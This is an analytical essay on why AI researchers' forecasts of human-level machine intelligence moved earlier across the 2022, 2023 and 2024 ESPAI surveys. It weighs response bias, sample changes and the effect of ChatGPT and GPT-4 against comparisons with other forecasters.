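The completion rates look more worrying than the response rates. More than a quarter of the people who started the 2022 survey didn't finish it, compared with one in twenty in 2023. If the people who left early were mostly sceptics, for example, the two sets of answers would not be comparable.

This matters little for the timing questions. Nobody answered both the HLMI and the FAOL question, so adding the two groups gives the number of people who contributed to a headline date. After data cleaning, that was 663 of 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,488 of 2,778 in 2023, or 90% in both years. Most of the people who dropped out in 2022 must have given their dates first.

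Respondents who left the 2022 survey early did not reach the question about how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity. That question went to everyone, but only 76% of respondents answered it in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. Comparisons of opinion about risk therefore require caution, because about a quarter of the 2022 sample is missing.

Skipped questions are an even smaller problem. In 2023, respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. They most often skipped the question about how many years until machines could do the job of AI researcher, the occupation whose forecast moved most clearly. Even so, 90% of those who saw that question answered it.

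### Two venues or six

The most obvious difference between the samples is the four venues added in 2023. To check their effect, Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the new venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by 0.25 years for HLMI and by 6.3 years for FAOL.

Both differences are negative in the paper's appendix, but Grace and colleagues don't say which group they subtracted from which. If they subtracted the new venues from the old ones, NeurIPS and ICML authors expected HLMI slightly sooner, and adding the new venues made the 2023 date later. If they did the reverse, adding the new venues made the date earlier and contributed to the shift.

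Including people who had published only at the new venues barely changed the HLMI date. They made up about 42% of those who opened the 2023 survey, so they moved the combined date by 42% of the quarter-year difference between the two groups, or about five weeks. They moved the FAOL date by about 2.6 years. In their main text, Grace and colleagues also describe the check as a comparison between NeurIPS and ICML authors and the full sample. On that description, the effect of adding the new venues is the whole difference, and a 2023 survey limited to the original venues would have shown a fall of about 13 years for HLMI and between 42 and 54 years for FAOL.

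This check covers only people who answered in 2023, so it can't show whether turnover made the group publishing at NeurIPS and ICML in 2022 more optimistic than the group publishing there in 2021.

However, turnover would have to be drastic to account for the result. If half the authors had been replaced within a year, the newcomers would have to give HLMI a 70% chance by 2060, compared with 50% among the people they replaced. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in HLMI forecasts by time in the field or by number of citations, but they had only about 210 people for the first comparison and 230 for the second. Assuming the same spread of opinion as before, the standard error of the difference between the least and most experienced quarters is about six percentage points, so a 20-point gap would probably have been visible. A five-point gap could easily have gone unnoticed,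 but with half the authors replaced it would produce only a quarter of the shift.

### Researchers educated in Asia

Where respondents took their first degree matters more than where they publish. In 2023, those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents. They also made up 39% of the people who answered the HLMI questions. Grace and colleagues count 624 educated in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere.

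If the share of respondents who had studied in Asia had risen by ten percentage points between the rounds, the average date would have moved 1.1 years earlier (a tenth of 11 years). If nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia, the rise to 39% would have moved the date 4.3 years earlier.

These figures are approximate because they average the two groups' 50% years directly, while AI Impacts averages probabilities and the groups' curves have different slopes. The most extreme case doesn't depend on this approximation. As with the two framings, the combined date must lie between the two groups' dates, so even a change from a sample with nobody educated in Asia to one with everybody educated there could move the date by at most 11 years, which is less than the actual shift of 13 years.

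This argument uses the 11-year gap from 2023, but the gap may have been wider in 2022. If it had been three times as wide, a ten-point rise in the share of respondents educated in Asia would account for about three years. Explaining all 13 years would still require a 2022 sample with almost nobody educated in Asia. But Grace and colleagues found that this group expected HLMI significantly sooner than people educated in North America in all three rounds, so the 2022 sample must have included a fair number of people educated in Asia.

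Neither the paper nor AI Impacts' results page gives the regional shares for 2022. Someone could try to count them in the anonymised data, but if the demographic questions came at the end, as they did in 2023, the count would leave out people who left the survey early. The same calculation isn't possible for the 48-year fall in FAOL, because no regional gap has been published for it.

### Who chose to reply

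In each round, about five in six of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't answer, and their views are unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought the 15% response rate was hard to excuse given the generous pay, and that bias was especially likely because the subject is so loaded.

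Grace and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism with an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 15% response rate is respectable by comparison, but it doesn't show that the respondents were typical.

The survey team also checked directly for bias in who replied, by looking up public information on random samples of 369 people who replied in 2023 and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited.

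Most of these traits had no significant connection with when people expected HLMI, but region did. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, so if they made up 39% of respondents, they made up about 46% of the people invited. A sample with that proportion would have put HLMI roughly ten months earlier. The correction is small, and it counts against the suspicion that the survey exaggerates how soon researchers expect HLMI.

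However, comparing demographic traits can't show whether researchers' views on HLMI affected who replied, which is the bias critics are concerned about. Two academics of the same age with the same number of citations can disagree completely about HLMI, and the comparison would look the same whichever of them replied.

Grace and colleagues point to the small share of respondents, 7.6%, who had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. This share puts a fairly tight limit on how far such respondents could have moved the average. Suppose all of them were absent in 2022, joined in 2023 and were certain of HLMI by 2060, while everyone else still gave it a 50% chance. The average would rise to 54%, less than halfway to the roughly 60% that the 2023 curve implies.

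But "a great deal" is a narrow category. On a similar question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose it, while 1,113 people, two fifths of all respondents, chose either that or "a lot". A researcher with only a moderate interest in the future of AI may still find an email about it more interesting than a colleague does.

### When a bias cancels

Suppose the people who reply to the survey expect HLMI *d* years sooner than the people who don't. If a share *r* of those invited reply, the published date is too early by

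(1 − *r*) × *d*

If *d* were 20 years, the 2022 date would be 16.6 years too early and the 2023 date 17.0 years too early. Both would be badly wrong as estimates of what the field believes, but the change between them would be off by only 0.4 years. The errors mostly cancel, as they do with the two framings, so much of the criticism of the response rate applies to the dates and not to the change between them.

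This works only if *d* is the same in both years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have changed who responded. A researcher who was newly excited or alarmed about AI might have answered in October 2023 but would have ignored the invitation in June 2022. If respondents were typical of the field in 2022 but expected HLMI 15 years sooner than non-respondents in 2023, that alone would produce the 13-year shift.

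To see how strong the selection would have to be, imagine a field in which half the researchers always expect HLMI in 2040 and the other half always expect it in 2080:

| Share of the 2040 group who reply | Share of the 2080 group who reply | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 17% | 2060 |
| 18% | 12% | 2056 |
| 25% | 5% | 2047 |

In the second row, the 2040 group is one and a half times as likely to reply, a difference about as large as the largest demographic difference Grace and colleagues found. This moves the date by four years, and it would take a fivefold difference to produce the whole shift.

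AI Impacts tried to prevent this sort of selection by sending an invitation that described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But the emails linked to earlier ESPAI rounds and carried the organisers' names. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that more people were likely to recognise the survey by 2023. In the FAQ, Grace says people who work on AI safety are often enthusiastic about the survey, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. She also knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their views. A very small informal poll suggested such people might make up 10% of those who don't reply, but she thinks that figure is too high.

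It is unclear how publicity about ChatGPT would have affected who answered. It might have attracted enthusiasts or, equally, researchers who were tired of the hype and wanted to say so. The demographic comparison doesn't help, because AI Impacts made it only for 2023.

The other answers in the survey are more useful, because opinions about the effects of AI should have moved if many more enthusiasts or worriers had replied in 2023. They mostly didn't. The average probability of an extremely good outcome from HLMI was 24% in 2022 and 23% in 2023. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 68% to 70%. The share who attributed people's concerns about AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research fell from 59% to 55%.

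The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. An influx of worried researchers would have raised it, although a quarter of the 2022 sample never answered this question. The truck-driver forecast barely changed and the forecasts for 11 narrow tasks moved later, which is evidence against a large influx of enthusiasts.

A fivefold change in relative response rates would be hard to miss in answers this steady, but a smaller change could go unnoticed. If researchers who expect HLMI early had become one and a half times as likely to reply as the rest (second row of the table), the change in who answered would explain about four of the thirteen years, leaving nine to be explained by something else.

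## What happened between the two surveys

Changes in who replied could explain some of the thirteen-year shift, but probably not most of it. If researchers really did come to expect HLMI sooner, something that happened between August 2022 and October 2023 presumably changed their minds. AI Impacts called this period "an eventful fourteen months", and it is hard to separate the effects of so many events with only two surveys.

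### From ChatGPT to the second survey

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts runs the 2022 survey |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its *Statement on AI Risk* |
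| 5 to 24 October 2023 | AI Impacts runs the 2023 survey |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |

ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, came out almost four months after the 2022 survey closed and ten months before the 2023 survey opened. GPT-4, a more capable model, followed almost seven months before the second survey. By October 2023, the first days of excitement had passed, and researchers had had time to try both and see where they failed.

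The first open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The second put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Grace and colleagues mention both as background to the 2023 survey, along with the executive order and the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. The order and the summit can't have influenced the answers directly, because both came after the survey closed.

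GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared eight days apart. A researcher who changed her forecast in April 2023 could have been responding to the model, to the letter or to colleagues arguing about both, and she might not know which.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT could have taught AI researchers. OpenAI built it on a model that had finished training early in 2022, and GPT-3, an earlier model of the same kind, dates from 2020. When answering the first survey, a researcher who followed language models closely could already have anticipated much of what ChatGPT would do. For researchers in other areas, ChatGPT may have been the first such model they tried. GPT-4 is more likely to have surprised the specialists too.

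### Learning, reacting and conforming

Suppose Ben, one of the invented respondents, gave 2052 as his 50% year for HLMI in the 2022 survey and 2040 in the 2023 survey. This could have happened in at least three ways.

A researcher whose forecast changed between the surveys may have learned something. Perhaps he had assumed that no program would hold a sensible conversation on any subject for another twenty years, and then he used GPT-4. In that case, his forecasts for writing and answering questions should have moved more than his forecast for folding laundry, because a chatbot's abilities are weak evidence of when a machine will fold laundry. His new forecast should also stay the same until he learns something else.

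The researcher may instead have had a passing reaction to the news, since the most vivid recent example of AI was the easiest to recall when the survey arrived. Such a reaction would probably move forecasts of all kinds, including many unrelated to chatbots. It would also wear off, so a later survey should find his forecast back near 2052.

Ben may also have conformed. In that case, his view of the technology didn't change, but 2052 began to sound out of touch once well-known colleagues were saying publicly that human-level AI would arrive soon. His date would stay early for as long as that opinion was popular, whatever AI systems could do. Conformity should mostly affect the questions that people argue about in public, since hardly anyone feels social pressure about questions like when a robot will assemble LEGO.

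If many researchers conformed, their forecasts should also have become more similar. Anyone could check this by comparing the spread of individual forecasts in the two surveys, using the anonymised answers that Grace and colleagues have released.

One researcher could do all three at once, so the useful question is which of them the answers fit best.

### The narrower milestones

The most detailed test of how forecasts moved comes from the 32 narrow tasks that AI Impacts included in both surveys. The combined forecasts moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 years for this average, but their standard deviation of 2.0 years across the 32 tasks implies about 0.35. Even with the larger standard error, the average shift is clearly different from zero.

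They also ran Yuen's test on each task in the fixed-probabilities half. Seven of the 32 reached *p* < .05, and the table shows them above three that did not:

| Task | Fall in horizon, 2022 to 2023 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Write fiction that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list | 6.06 years | 2.42 to 9.70 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.00 years | 1.11 to 8.90 |
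| Beat the fastest runners in a 5 km city race with a two-legged robot | 3.54 years | 0.29 to 6.80 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2.74 years | 1.06 to 4.41 |
| Learn to translate a new spoken language from subtitled films | 2.70 years | 0.77 to 4.63 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2.25 years | 0.19 to 4.32 |
| Build a 3D model of a scene and film it from a new angle | 1.90 years | 0.15 to 3.65 |
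| Fold laundry | 0.67 years | −3.36 to 4.69 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | −0.44 years | −2.60 to 1.72 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.53 years | −7.19 to 0.12 |

Five of the seven involve language, as we would expect if language models drove the update. AI Impacts gave "What causes the demographic transition?" as an example of a question without a settled answer, and people were asking ChatGPT this sort of question in 2023.

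By chance alone, one or two of the 32 tests should have p-values below .05. The probability of seven or more would be about one in a thousand if the tests were independent, but they aren't quite, because each respondent answered questions about four tasks.

These falls include the 1.2 years between the surveys. Subtracting that time leaves only the interval for bestselling fiction above zero, although the intervals for questions without settled answers and speech transcription miss by only about a tenth of a year. A strict correction for 32 tests would lower the significance threshold to about .0016, which even bestselling fiction (*p* = .0038) doesn't meet, so no single task can support much of a conclusion.

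Comparing groups of tasks is more informative. Thirteen of the 32 tasks can be classed as mainly involving language. These include translation, speech, question answering, writing, telephone banking, simple Python code and explaining a move in a computer game. Their forecast horizons fell by an average of 2.6 years, compared with 1.0 year for the other nineteen. After adjusting for the time between the surveys, the forecast dates for the language tasks moved 1.4 years earlier on average, and those for the other tasks moved slightly later.

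The difference doesn't come only from the two largest falls, since the medians are 2.5 and 1.0 years. It also remains if transcription, reading text aloud and explaining game moves go into the other group; the averages are then 2.8 and 1.1 years. If each task counts as one observation, the original gap is about three times its standard error. But the grouping was chosen after the results were known, so the gap is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be.

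General excitement about AI should also have brought forward the forecasts for laundry, LEGO and StarCraft, but those forecasts did not detectably move earlier. That counts against a passing reaction as the whole explanation. Conformity is harder to rule out because language models were also the main topic of discussion, though public debate about AI rarely covers tasks like transcribing speech in a noisy room.

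Some results don't fit an update about language models. The clearest is the robot race, since ChatGPT has no bearing on how fast a two-legged robot can run. Chance could reasonably explain this result, as one or two false positives are expected and the interval easily includes a fall of 1.2 years. Chance could also explain the result for the virtual-world task, whose forecast moved later and narrowly missed statistical significance.

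Oddly, the horizon for writing high-school history essays fell by only 1.24 years, no more than the time between the surveys, even though chatbots had become notorious for writing them. Respondents probably already thought the task was close, so the horizon had little room to fall further. Forecasts for proving publishable mathematical theorems didn't move either, but the interval around that estimate extends about seven years in each direction, so a fairly large change could have gone undetected.

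### Why HLMI moved so much further

The average forecast for individual tasks moved one year earlier, while the forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Some of this difference is only a matter of scale, but it could also mean that researchers became much more excited about human-level AI than their knowledge of particular tasks justified.

In 2023 respondents put the 50% date within ten years for 33 of the 39 tasks on the full list, which included seven new ones. A date that near can't move thirteen years earlier, as the HLMI date did. The HLMI horizon fell by 37%, and the same percentage cut would bring a task six years away closer by 2.2 years. Since 1.2 of those years passed between the surveys, the task's date would move one year earlier, as the average task's did. For a task ten years away, the date would move about 2.5 years earlier. Researchers may therefore have shortened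 near and distant horizons in similar proportions, with truck driving as an exception. The flatness of the HLMI curve also adds to the difference between the HLMI and task shifts.

Researchers may also have changed their minds about whether one approach can be extended to everything, which HLMI depends on but none of the 32 tasks measures. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could each do a little of many tasks that researchers had previously tackled with separate programs. A researcher might have kept nearly all her task forecasts but concluded that reaching HLMI would take fewer new ideas than she had thought. The large fall in the forecast for automating AI researchers' work also fits this explanation, since a field that could automate its own research might automate the remaining tasks sooner.

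AI Impacts didn't ask respondents whether this was their reasoning, and publicity or fashion could also explain the pattern. If either influenced the survey, it should have affected the HLMI forecasts most, because researchers have very little basis for choosing a date and may never find out whether they were right. They have some basis for predicting when software will transcribe noisy speech, and they'll learn within a few years if they were wrong.

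The thirteen-to-one ratio is therefore not much help in choosing between the explanations. The difference between language tasks and other tasks is better evidence, though the changes are only a year or two.

### What else researchers did and didn't revise

Some questions in the survey weren't about dates, and their answers make a few versions of the story less likely.

AI Impacts asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% said the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so the second half covered about the last two and a half years, nearly half of which fell between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If most researchers had seen a sudden acceleration in their own work, the share would probably have risen by more than four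 percentage points between those surveys.

This counts against the idea that respondents learned mainly from their own research, but less so against the idea that they learned from language models, which most of them may not have worked on. A robotics specialist could see no acceleration in her own field and still move her HLMI forecast earlier after using GPT-4.

Opinion about what would follow HLMI also changed little. Respondents considered the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both surveys, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The question offers only five broad answers, so it would miss a modest change, but a large rise in enthusiasm should have shown up.

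The open letters seem to have had little effect on researchers' views of the danger. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in both rounds, and the mean fell. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 39% chose faster progress. The field had not largely adopted the pause letter's position, though there is no 2022 figure for comparison.

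If researchers conformed to anything, it was probably the idea that human-level AI was coming soon, and not the letters' alarm about extinction. They would have had to adopt that idea without most of the hopes and fears that came with it. This is possible, since people who were excited about AI and people who were frightened of it agreed that it was moving fast.

### The survey of December 2024

The explanations differ most clearly over what should happen next, and there is now a later survey to check. The fourth ESPAI round, in December 2024, came fourteen months after the third. The 50% years that Portfolio gives for it continue the series like this:

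| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| HLMI horizon | 38 years | 24 years | 18 years |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| FAOL horizon | 142 years | 93 years | 74 years |

After the 2023 survey, the HLMI date moved five years earlier and the FAOL date eighteen years earlier. As a share of the horizon, the two falls are again similar, at about a quarter for HLMI and a fifth for FAOL. If the 2023 forecast had been a reaction to ChatGPT that later wore off, the HLMI date should have moved back towards 2060.

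The further fall of five years, to 2042, is probably real too, though this is less certain than for the earlier fall. If the HLMI question went to the same share of respondents as in 2023, about 970 people answered it, and the standard error of the 2042 date should be about a year. An error that small could not account for the difference between 2042 and 2060.

The fourth sample differs from the third. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and the response rate was 10%, down from 15%. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the 2042 date is too late as an estimate of the whole field's opinion. These differences would have to shift the date by about eighteen years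 in total to conceal a rebound.

The passing-reaction explanation can't be ruled out, because each new system may have set off fresh excitement before the last burst faded. OpenAI, for example, previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, only three months before the survey. But this version of the explanation drops the prediction that made the original testable, and a reaction that new systems keep renewing for two years is hard to tell apart from learning.

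The lack of a rebound in 2024 does much less to show whether researchers were learning or conforming. Someone who learned from GPT-4 in 2023 would keep her shortened forecast in 2024, and so would someone who was following a public mood that hadn't changed back. A lasting change in the kind of researcher who replies would also keep the forecasts from rebounding.

The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier twice in a row, which slightly complicates the simplest explanation, that researchers were learning from new evidence. A forecaster who has fully absorbed the evidence should expect her future revisions to cancel out on average, because if she could tell in 2023 that she would give HLMI a higher probability a year later, she should have raised it already. The two shifts may mean that AI progress beat expectations twice. They may also mean that researchers took in the evidence of 2022 and 2023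 slowly, or that the mood kept changing. Two shifts are too few to conclude much from.

Answers to the other questions in the 2024 survey were fairly steady, as they had been the year before. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 70% to 72%, and the share who thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%. The exception was the median probability that respondents gave to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which rose from 5% to 10%. Respondents tend to answer this question with either 5% or 10%, so a fairly small change in opinion can double the median.

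### Forecasters outside the survey

If forecasters unconnected to ESPAI revised their dates at the same time, then AI Impacts' mailing list and question order can't be the main cause of the shift between the surveys. The best comparison would be with a group that forecast the arrival of human-level AI before ChatGPT came out and answered the same question again afterwards.

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Ezra Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from 88 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and from specialists in AI and other sources of catastrophic risk.

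The tournament results that Grace and colleagues cite are about extinction, not timing. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. A later change in those figures would be a poor guide to HLMI dates, since extinction estimates and HLMI dates didn't move together in ESPAI.

To measure how forecasts changed after ChatGPT's release, the same people would have to answer before and after it. Because of the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts, comparing superforecasters from before the release with AI experts from after it would mostly measure the difference between the two groups.

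Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and update forecasts, has a long-running question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The 2039 figure appears to come from a literature review that Keith Wynroe and colleagues published in January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. Because both medians date from after the release, we can't tell from them whether it caused a sudden drop.

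Forecasts also kept getting earlier among a separate group of people, the forecasters on Metaculus. The Metaculus median moved eight years earlier in about two years, and the ESPAI date moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. Both shifts average roughly four years per calendar year. The match is probably a coincidence, since the two questions define general AI differently and people can join or leave the Metaculus forecast at any time. But because both forecasts moved earlier, it is less likely that the later ESPAI shift came only from a change in who responded to the survey.

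*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that forecasts made a similar move over a longer period of about five years, from around the middle of the century towards the near term. It also finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. The period begins well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and ends in early 2026, so this evidence can't show that the change began with the release either.

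Some specialists had forecast early dates before these events. In a post from August 2022, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2040 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Transformative AI is a different milestone from HLMI, but her date was seven years earlier than the one respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave for HLMI.

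Not everyone in those circles agreed with Cotra. Grace and colleagues list a 2021 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, that gave 2060. But forecasts around 2040 were circulating before ChatGPT, and the wider field has since moved towards them. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because the new systems convinced them that people like Cotra had been right, or because her view had become the respectable one to hold. The forecasts would look the same in either case, so to tell which explanation is right, AI Impacts would have to ask people who changed their dates why they did, and preferably compare their answers with forecasts they made before ChatGPT.
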